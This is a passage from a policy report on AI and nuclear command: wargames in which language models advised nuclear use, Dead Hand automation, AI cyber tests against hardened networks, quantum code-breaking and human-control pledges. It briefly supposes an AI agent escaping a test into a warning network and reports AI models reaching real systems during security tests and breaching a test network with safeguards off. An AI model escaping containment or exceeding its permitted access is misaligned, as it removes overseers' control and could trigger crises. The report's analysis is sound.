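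Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the three that played. The games are even weaker evidence of how states would behave, since real leaders have advisers, domestic opponents and their own lives to consider. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

Payne's results are more useful as a warning about the advice AI models might give. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of the scenarios. But a warning of incoming missiles leaves very little time to decide, and a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might give different advice then.

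### Perimeter

Once a leader has decided, the order must reach the forces even if the capital no longer exists. AI could help by searching the command networks for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. The Soviet Union went further and partly automated the order itself. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, came into service in 1985, according to Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. Beudot and Schwartz and Horowitz describe a sequence like this:

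1. After someone had switched the system on, sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks and changes in air pressure.
2. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed to duty officers in a protected bunker.
4. The officers could fire command missiles, which would broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles as they flew.

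David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, called the officers a "human firewall" in the ABC News article *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Some people think the officers would have followed their orders automatically, while others think they would have hesitated.

Hoffman said that Perimeter was meant to take pressure off ageing Soviet leaders, not to deter the United States. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and in this respect the system was stabilising. It was also safer than a system that launches on warning alone, because it needed evidence of a nuclear explosion and people still had to act.

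### Should retaliation be automatic?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their reasoning, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might cripple NC3 before the president could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". If an enemy knew that retaliation would follow regardless, it would gain less by attacking the command system.

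The worked example partly supports the argument, because making the retaliation order certain to arrive raises the index from 0.51 to 0.94. But the index does not account for retaliation that starts when nobody has attacked. If an automated system had been set to launch on warning, the false alarm of September 1983 could have started a war. A system that waited for explosions would be less vulnerable to false alarms, but its sensors and software could still fail, and an intruder might tamper with them. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which automated flight-control software failed. An automated launch system would be harder to test than that software, which Boeing could try on real flights.

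Countries can make retaliation more certain without automating it. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons to military commanders in various circumstances. Delegation risks unauthorised use, but a commander, unlike an automated system, can doubt a warning. Submarines at sea can also survive long enough to receive a launch order hours or days after an attack. A country with many of them gains little from automatic retaliation, while one with few survivable weapons and a vulnerable leadership has more reason to want it. Participants in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* concluded that Russia needed an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States did not.

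Even strong supporters of military AI have been wary of using it here. In 2019, while promoting AI throughout the American armed forces, Shanahan said nuclear command and control was "one area where I pause" (Klare, *Assessing the Dangers*, 2023). According to Schwartz and Horowitz, nearly all scholars, including those who expect AI to improve warning, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use.

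### Automated threats

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a computer would have a similar effect.

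Their survey experiments described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin first warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons. He then explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some participants read that Russia's military would act on Putin's orders, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The members of Parliament (MPs) in the third sample read both versions of the threat.

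Explicit threats worked better than vague ones in all three samples. In the first sample, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying it fell from 54% to 45%. Comparing the two explicit threats shows that automation had a less consistent effect.

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | British MPs, October 2024 |
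|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Less support for defying the threat | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

The first survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Later surveys left this out, which made them a harder test. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have backed down because they felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or because backing down from an unprecedented threat would be easier to explain to voters.

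Explicit threats also had drawbacks for the side making them. In the first survey, they led the public to see Russia as more dangerous, and made people more willing to raise military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to any of these effects.

The surveys measured how dangerous people thought automation was, which may differ from how dangerous it is. Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find it hard to prove that its system was on, and even harder to prove that it had kept no secret way of stopping a launch. If its opponent suspected a hidden override, the threat would lose much of its added force, but the risk of an accident would remain. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but warn that they may tempt some governments.

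### What is known about current use

Public evidence about AI in nuclear command is thin, and experts describe it differently. In November 2024 the Arms Control Association wrote that China, Russia and the United States were installing AI-powered data analysis and decision support in their conventional and nuclear command systems. Less than a year later, Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its formal decision procedures. They may disagree partly about what counts as integrating AI into NC3. A program that filters missile tracks is part of NC3 if the term includes warning sensors, but it is far removed from the president's decision.

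The United States has disclosed the most about its nuclear uses of AI. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that these uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though work continues on AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for AI that could make sense of confusing missile-defence data. The Air Force also wants AI to help manage Minuteman III nuclear missile maintenance data, which is now scattered across 60 systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up decision-making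 but "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

Much less is public about Russia and China. Official statements from nuclear powers other than the United States often present AI as a tool that helps people make faster and better-informed decisions, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks. China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control nuclear use, but that policy statement does not reveal what software Chinese warning centres run. Outsiders also can't tell whether Russia has added AI to Perimeter. This secrecy is a problem because, as Shanahan notes, the mere belief that a rival is automating its nuclear command could be destabilising.

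### What the human sees

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* dismisses much of the worry, arguing that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine or blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. That is plausible when a president knows the advice comes from a machine. But Soviet leaders did not have to hand VRYAN any decision for it to affect how likely they thought war was.

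The first of five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command and control. In practice, having a human "in the loop" has meant that people check information from the command system, deal with technical faults and decide whether to launch. AI could change how information is checked even if the launch decision stays with the president. One program might remove false tracks, another might match the remaining tracks to a known missile, and a third might combine the result with intelligence reports and list possible responses. The president would then choose a response based on an assessment produced largely by software.

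As in the search for submarines, agreement between two sensors is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If the same program processes both signals, it may misread both in the same way, and an officer may mistake the shared error for confirmation.

Some of that software may lie outside the nuclear command system. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many other networks and sensors feed information into them. An analyst might use a language model for an ordinary intelligence summary that later shapes a nuclear assessment, without anyone recording that AI was used. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI shaping "what commanders believe to be true", more than from giving it authority over weapons. He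 had warned a year earlier that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation.

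## Cyberattack and quantum code-breaking against nuclear command networks

An intruder in a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network might hide a warning, invent one or stop an order from arriving. These networks connect sites, aircraft and submarines thousands of kilometres apart, and no government can guard every cable and radio channel between them. Armed forces therefore rely on encryption to keep outsiders from reading messages, and on authentication to prove who sent them and that nobody has altered them. Authentication matters more for a launch order, because a forged order could start a war, while a real one soon stops being secret.

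### Why a suspected intrusion is dangerous

A government that doubts its orders will get through has a reason to act early. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recalls a Cold War fear that conventional operations could convince a government that an attack on its nuclear leadership was imminent, leaving it with a choice to "use it or lose it".

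In the earlier example where an attacker can find three quarters of the missiles, a government should strike first only if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above about 85%. If it thinks an intruder has an even chance of blocking its retaliation, the threshold falls to about 59%. This assumes that an order to strike first would still get through. An intruder who could block retaliation might also be able to block a first strike, and then acting early would gain nothing.

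Intrusions are also hard to interpret. Spying on a network and preparing to disable it require much the same access, so a defender who finds foreign code in a warning system can't easily tell which the intruder intended. Finding no such code is only weak evidence that the system is secure, because skilled intruders hide their traces.

Some intrusions may be accidental. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. If a model reached a nuclear command network during such a test, the network's owner would have to decide whether a foreign government had sent it.

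### Networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces

Sharing satellites and communication links between nuclear and conventional operations saves money and can give a nuclear order more routes to its destination. It also gives an enemy in a conventional war good military reasons to attack those links, and such an attack risks the same misreading that a strike on a shared command post does.

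Ukraine's Operation Spider Web, in June 2025, created a similar ambiguity with a physical attack. Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airfields, apparently to destroy aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles at it. Wan cites estimates that 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons. Moscow had to judge whether Ukraine had meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces and whether Western governments had helped. Some Russian experts suggested a nuclear response, but officials did not.

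That outcome is somewhat reassuring, but Russia could count its damaged bombers, whereas the victim of a cyberattack on a shared network may not know what still works. Cyber operations during the war in Ukraine have affected satellite infrastructure and triggered false missile alarms. Wan points out that states do not agree on when a cyber operation counts as a use of force. Several small intrusions might together count as a use of force even if none does alone, and ministries within one government may disagree about whether they do.

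Separate nuclear networks would make an attacker's intentions clearer. They would also leave fewer routes for sending orders, and an enemy who wanted to stop retaliation would know which network to attack.

### How AI has changed cyber operations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported at the time that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

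AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table gives results for three OpenAI models, taken from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
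|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

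*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion. The network was small and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

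Zero Energy is weak evidence that a model could get into the core of a nuclear command system. The models started with a connection to the network, whereas governments try to isolate their most sensitive systems. Some military equipment is so specialised that an attacker can't buy a copy to practise on. An intrusion meant to stop retaliation must also work at a chosen moment, perhaps years after the intruder got in. It must do so without a full rehearsal.

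The results apply more to the ordinary networks that, as Shanahan notes, feed information into NC3. They also show how cheap it has become to attempt an attack. If a model can attack a hardened network for a few hundred dollars, more states can make more attempts, and every nuclear-armed government has more reason to suspect that one has succeeded.

Defenders can use AI too, and Martin reports that software makers issued security patches at record rates in the summer of 2026. But Dave Chismon, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none had exploited a new kind of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged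 all organisations to reassess their resilience.

### What a quantum computer could decode

In a symmetric code, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which someone has to deliver in advance. Armed forces can deliver it by courier or while a submarine is in port. Public-key codes make this delivery unnecessary. Each user publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line. The published key also lets anyone check the user's digital signature.

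The most widely used public-key codes depend on hard problems such as factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way to do this on a quantum computer. His method can be followed by hand for the number 15:

1. Take successive powers of 7 and keep the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has a length of four.
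2. Raise 7 to half that length, which gives 7² = 49.
3. Take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with it is 5. These are the prime factors of 15.

For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process the remainders together as overlapping waves, and the wrong cycle lengths largely cancel out.

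Well-designed symmetric codes contain no known pattern of this kind. A quantum computer could still search for the key faster, in about the square root of the usual number of steps. For a 256-bit key, that reduces 2^256 steps to 2^128. At a billion billion steps a second, the search would still take about ten trillion years.

A large quantum computer would therefore not let an enemy read or forge launch orders that a good symmetric code protects. Governments don't publish which codes they use in each part of NC3, but public-key codes are more likely in the systems around the launch order, such as data networks and software updates. If an enemy could forge a manufacturer's signature, military equipment might accept altered software as genuine, and code-breaking would then help with intrusion as well as spying.

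Post-quantum codes are meant to withstand quantum computers, as NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) explains. They run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that Shor's method doesn't solve. Many use lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in several hundred.

An enemy can record encrypted traffic now and decode it once a large enough quantum computer exists. An old launch order would be worthless by then, but submarine patrol patterns, war plans and network designs can stay sensitive for decades. Suppose a navy needs 10 years to replace its public-key codes and its messages must stay secret for 25 years. The last messages sent under the old codes will need protection until 35 years from now, so a quantum computer built before then could expose messages that are still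 sensitive.

### New attacks and warnings in 2026

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms themselves. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both and notes that neither attack affects any system in use.

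On 30 November, Anthropic published broader results on lattices, chiefly a quantum attack on structured lattices. Their regularities make codes more efficient but give an attacker more to exploit. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use these lattices.

The attack matters because its running time grows more slowly than exponentially. When the number of structured components is fixed, the running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each component. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log n) from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas 2^n would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. These figures only compare rates of growth, because they leave out constants that make the actual running time enormous.

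The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls this scale "galactic". The standards also keep n at 256 and add components to increase security, so the slower growth doesn't apply to them directly. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and some of its other results support codes based on unstructured lattices.

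CIRG expects the attack to improve, but doesn't know whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum codes, because a quantum computer could break existing public-key codes with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also advises combining codes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can replace a code quickly. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

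On 2 December, after AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", the NSA (2026), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum codes. National security systems are a legal category that includes systems for commanding military forces. The NSA's announcement did not name the affected cryptographic systems. The NCSC said that the discoveries were separate from the lattice results. There was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to a joint American statement reported in EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

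The secrecy gives time to replace weak codes before others learn how to break them. But it also reveals to Russia and China that the United States knows of unpublished weaknesses, perhaps in codes they use too. They may fear that the United States can read their messages, whether or not it can.

### Could states limit quantum computing?

A limit on building quantum computers would apply to hardware. *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* (Rand, 2023) notes that hardware is easier to define and control than software because inspectors can test it in observable ways. But a machine large enough to break public-key codes could also simulate molecules and materials for industry, so a cap low enough to protect the codes would ban some of the most useful civilian machines. Counting qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, wouldn't be enough to define the cap, because a machine's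 power also depends on how often its qubits make errors.

The reward for cheating would also be high, so verification would have to be almost perfect. A single hidden quantum computer could decode recorded traffic from every country that had relied on the old codes, whereas a few hidden warheads make little difference to the balance between two large arsenals.

Export controls are easier to adopt because they don't need a rival's consent. In the 1970s the United States and Britain agreed to restrict sales of high-end computers to the Eastern Bloc, although they disagreed about simpler ones. Rand expects such controls to work less well now, because more private companies are involved and the range of hardware and software is wider. Controls may delay a rival's quantum computer, but they don't restrain the country that imposes them. The rival may see them as part of a race and spend more on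 its own programme.

States could instead allow the machines but promise not to use them against NC3. Violations would be hard to detect, because a state that records radio messages and decodes them at home leaves no trace on the victim's network. Violations of a pledge not to disrupt NC3 would be easier to detect, but that pledge would not cover code-breaking. Governments also have a defensible reason to read a rival's messages, since these may show that no attack is coming. Wan considers restraints on new capabilities unlikely because nuclear-armed states want an advantage and other states want to catch up.

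Changing codes requires neither a rival's agreement nor inspections. It also protects against a danger that limits on quantum computers would not address, since AI may find ways to break old codes using ordinary computers. As with Schelling's padlocks, each side can benefit if the other protects itself, because a rival that trusts its own orders has less reason to act early. The case for limiting quantum computers to protect NC3 is therefore weak, at least as long as post-quantum codes remain secure. Rand's proposal for advanced computing in general is also largely unilateral. She wants the United States to set clear performance measures and test new systems before deploying them, partly because exaggerated claims can drive an arms race.

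### What new codes cannot fix

New encryption can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. Governments can only change what those messages describe, such as plans and patrol patterns, and a submarine's design is harder to change than its route.

Some equipment is also hard to update. Devices often check that their software is genuine using a code built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that replacing it may be difficult or impossible after purchase. The agency advises operators to buy equipment with spare memory and processing power for future codes, and to replace hardware where necessary. Nuclear command equipment can stay in service for decades, so a poor choice now could last as long.

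The new codes could also turn out to be weaker than expected, as HAWK did. Combining a lattice code with one based on different mathematics reduces this risk, because an attacker then has to break both.

Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to finish switching to quantum-resistant cryptography at the same time. A country that falls behind may believe that its rivals can read its messages or forge its software updates, and it may react by dispersing its weapons or delegating launch authority. The US standards agency NIST publishes its new algorithms, which makes it easier for other countries to catch up, but a government may distrust a standard that a rival has endorsed.

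Encryption protects a message only while it travels between the sender's and receiver's equipment. An intruder inside a command post's computers can read an order before the sender encrypts it, or stop it from leaving. Protecting against this requires isolated equipment, backup channels and staff who can notice when a message does not arrive.

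## Commitments to human control over nuclear weapons

A state can replace its codes and add backup channels without consulting anyone, but it needs at least a public promise to convince a rival that no machine will start a nuclear war. Since 2022, several nuclear-armed states have promised that people, not machines, will decide on nuclear use. This commitment to human control is the only restraint on adopting AI in nuclear forces that governments have stated so far. How much each government has given up depends on the wording of its promise.

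### The pledges of 2022 and 2024

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also recognises China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states. The three governments promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, and described this as long-standing policy. The paper is not legally binding, so any of them could change its policy without breaking a treaty.

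The word "informing" extends this pledge to at least some of the warnings and analysis that reach a president before the decision, and "executing" extends it to the steps that follow. But the three governments did not list the critical actions, so each can decide for itself whether, for example, software that removes false missile tracks performs one.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment on 16 November 2024, when they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This was a political statement, not a treaty. It does not define control or provide a way to check compliance, and it does not cover warning, planning or the transmission of orders.

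In a speech in September 2026, Shanahan distinguished nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, which also includes the hardware and software leaders use to exercise it. The 2024 statement covers the authority but not the equipment, so a government could comply with it while software selected and summarised everything the president saw. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was referring to the analysis of large data streams, which the 2024 statement allows.

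### Resolution 80/23

UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also covers the equipment. The Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell relevant international forums voluntarily how they do so, "without prejudice to national security".

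The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". It doesn't define control or oversight, provide for verification, or ban AI from any part of NC3. It also doesn't cover AI outside NC3, such as software that searches for submarines or plans conventional strikes.

The Assembly passed the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it, along with six nuclear-armed states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani, of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarise the reasons several of these states gave.

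| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | – |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other recognised nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text missed risks outside NC3, and overlooked differences in how states run NC3 and what they disclose |
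| India | Abstained | – |

Pakistan's first point is a good one, because an AI-planned conventional strike on a nuclear command post could start a crisis even if both sides kept full human control over their nuclear weapons.

### Why supporters of human control voted no

The United States, Britain and France had promised human control three years before the resolution, and its preamble quotes earlier pledges by all three and by China. Voting against the resolution therefore did not mean supporting automatic launches.

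Their complaint about AI's benefits describes the text accurately. The preamble warns of malfunctions, intrusions, biased data and shorter decision times, while the only opportunities it mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. It doesn't mention that better software might prevent false alarms. But the resolution doesn't forbid such software. It calls for human control over systems "that integrate" AI, which assumes that some will, so Britain could have voted for it and still used AI to filter missile warnings.

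Other features of the resolution may have mattered more. The 2022 pledge lets the three governments judge which actions are critical, whereas the resolution applies to NC3 systems as a whole. The resolution also asks nuclear-armed states to publish doctrine on a subject they prefer to keep secret. It presents human control as a stopgap until total nuclear disarmament, a framing these states have often resisted. RSIS suggests that they opposed even a non-binding text because it could create expectations about their conduct.

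Votes on a companion resolution, which covered military AI in general and called for informal exchanges in Geneva, help to separate these motives. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia against. Britain and France did not oppose it, so their objection seems specific to the nuclear text. The US objection was broader. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden, so a change of government explains at least part of its opposition.

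Russia is the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states with no pledge quoted in the resolution, and no comparable Russian pledge is publicly known. Its call for nuclear-weapon states to talk first would probably move the matter into the five countries' existing dialogue, which excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Russia may also have a military reason for caution, because a pledge would raise questions about how much of Perimeter, a system it inherited, is automatic. If officers still have to fire the command missiles, Russia could give the 2024 pledge without changing anything.

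The Assembly put AI in nuclear command, control and communications on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. This gives the resolution's supporters a regular chance to ask nuclear-armed states what they have done, even if those states again decline to vote for a resolution.

### What Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026

The United States and China took up AI again in a separate channel on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and agreed to create a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent wanted the two sides to discuss protocols for dangers such as runaway AI agents and non-state actors in cyberspace, according to the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞, in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He did not mention nuclear command.

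Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. The two governments then published nearly identical passages on the dialogue, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both describe exchanges on the "risks and benefits" of the technology and a bilateral channel for incidents. They differ in small ways:

- The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council that it would occur "in November 2026".
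- The American text refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text refers to "AI".

A larger difference is that China's account of the presidents' meeting, as Lonergan quotes it, includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control", while the American passage on the dialogue has no equivalent. Lonergan thinks the Chinese sentence echoes the 2024 agreement, but it is broader, because it applies to all AI, civilian as well as military, and weaker, because it leaves out the agreement's reference to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither passage creates a legal obligation.

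The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That work might do more for nuclear stability than the AI dialogue, since a misread signal would be most dangerous in a crisis between armed forces.

China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to keep talking to Washington through the AI dialogue, while stressing the central role of the United Nations, Xinhua reported. Trump said at the time of the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

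### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention military or nuclear decisions. It mentions an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but Xi used this phrase for relations as a whole, including trade and drug enforcement, not in its nuclear sense. The declaration the two presidents issued with Vladimir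 Putin the same day contained no arms control commitments, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans must always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026).

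If Bessent is right, the understanding, unlike the 2024 statement, covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. But the only public account of it is one official's description. Involvement is also a weaker standard than control, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation without time to check it is involved in the decision but does not control it. Bessent did not define a "major" action. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

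It is unclear whether officials held the exchange planned for November. The presidents discussed AI, and that discussion may have been the exchange both governments meant. The Reuters report mentions no separate session, and neither government is known to have announced one.

### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. They would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures can succeed without limiting anything; the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, for example, did not remove any missiles.

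The incident channel could matter for nuclear forces even though its creators had other dangers in mind. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered a network that feeds data to a Chinese warning centre, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the American military had sent it. A prompt message from Washington could help, but only if the company had noticed the escape and told the government, and Beijing believed the explanation. A government would be easier to believe in a serious incident if it had used the channel honestly for minor ones.

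Lonergan's description fits the dialogue and the channel better than it fits the 2024 pledge. The pledge limits what governments may adopt, because a government that handed its launch decision to a computer would break it. But it has no verification, so it lies somewhere between a confidence-building measure and a treaty limit.

### What each wording would rule out

Four cases show how much the commitments differ. The entries are interpretations of the published texts, since no government has said how it would apply its commitment.

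| | US, Britain and France, 2022 | US and China, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 | US–China understanding, as Bessent described it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides to launch | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A leader switches on a system that may later launch by itself | Ruled out | Unclear | Probably ruled out | Unclear |
| AI filters warnings or drafts strike options | Allowed with human involvement | Allowed | Allowed with human oversight | Allowed |
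| AI tracks a rival's submarines | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The second case resembles Perimeter without its duty officers. A government could argue that the leader who switched the system on had made the decision and the machine was only carrying it out. The 2022 wording rules out this argument because it also requires human control over execution. The 2024 wording does not clearly rule it out, although this is the kind of automation that a state with a vulnerable leadership is most likely to want.

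In the third case, even the stricter wordings require only that people be involved or exercise oversight. An officer watching a screen may meet that requirement without being able to tell that the software has made a mistake. Shanahan considers this the main danger. He called the 2024 agreement "an important starting point" and hoped that Trump and Xi would begin turning it into concrete risk-reduction measures. Their September announcements included no such measures for nuclear weapons.

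### Making the pledge operational

The Arms Control Association calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient. It points out that there are no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable, and that nuclear-weapon states have not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle. It wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control. Its later article, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), also calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

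The association, the General Assembly and Bessent each suggested some of the safeguards below. Independent warning and bans on specified functions also address weaknesses described in earlier sections.

- **Published doctrine.** Each state would explain which nuclear tasks people must perform, as resolution 80/23 urges.
- **Independent warning.** Two sources that share no software would have to confirm an attack before leaders considered a response.
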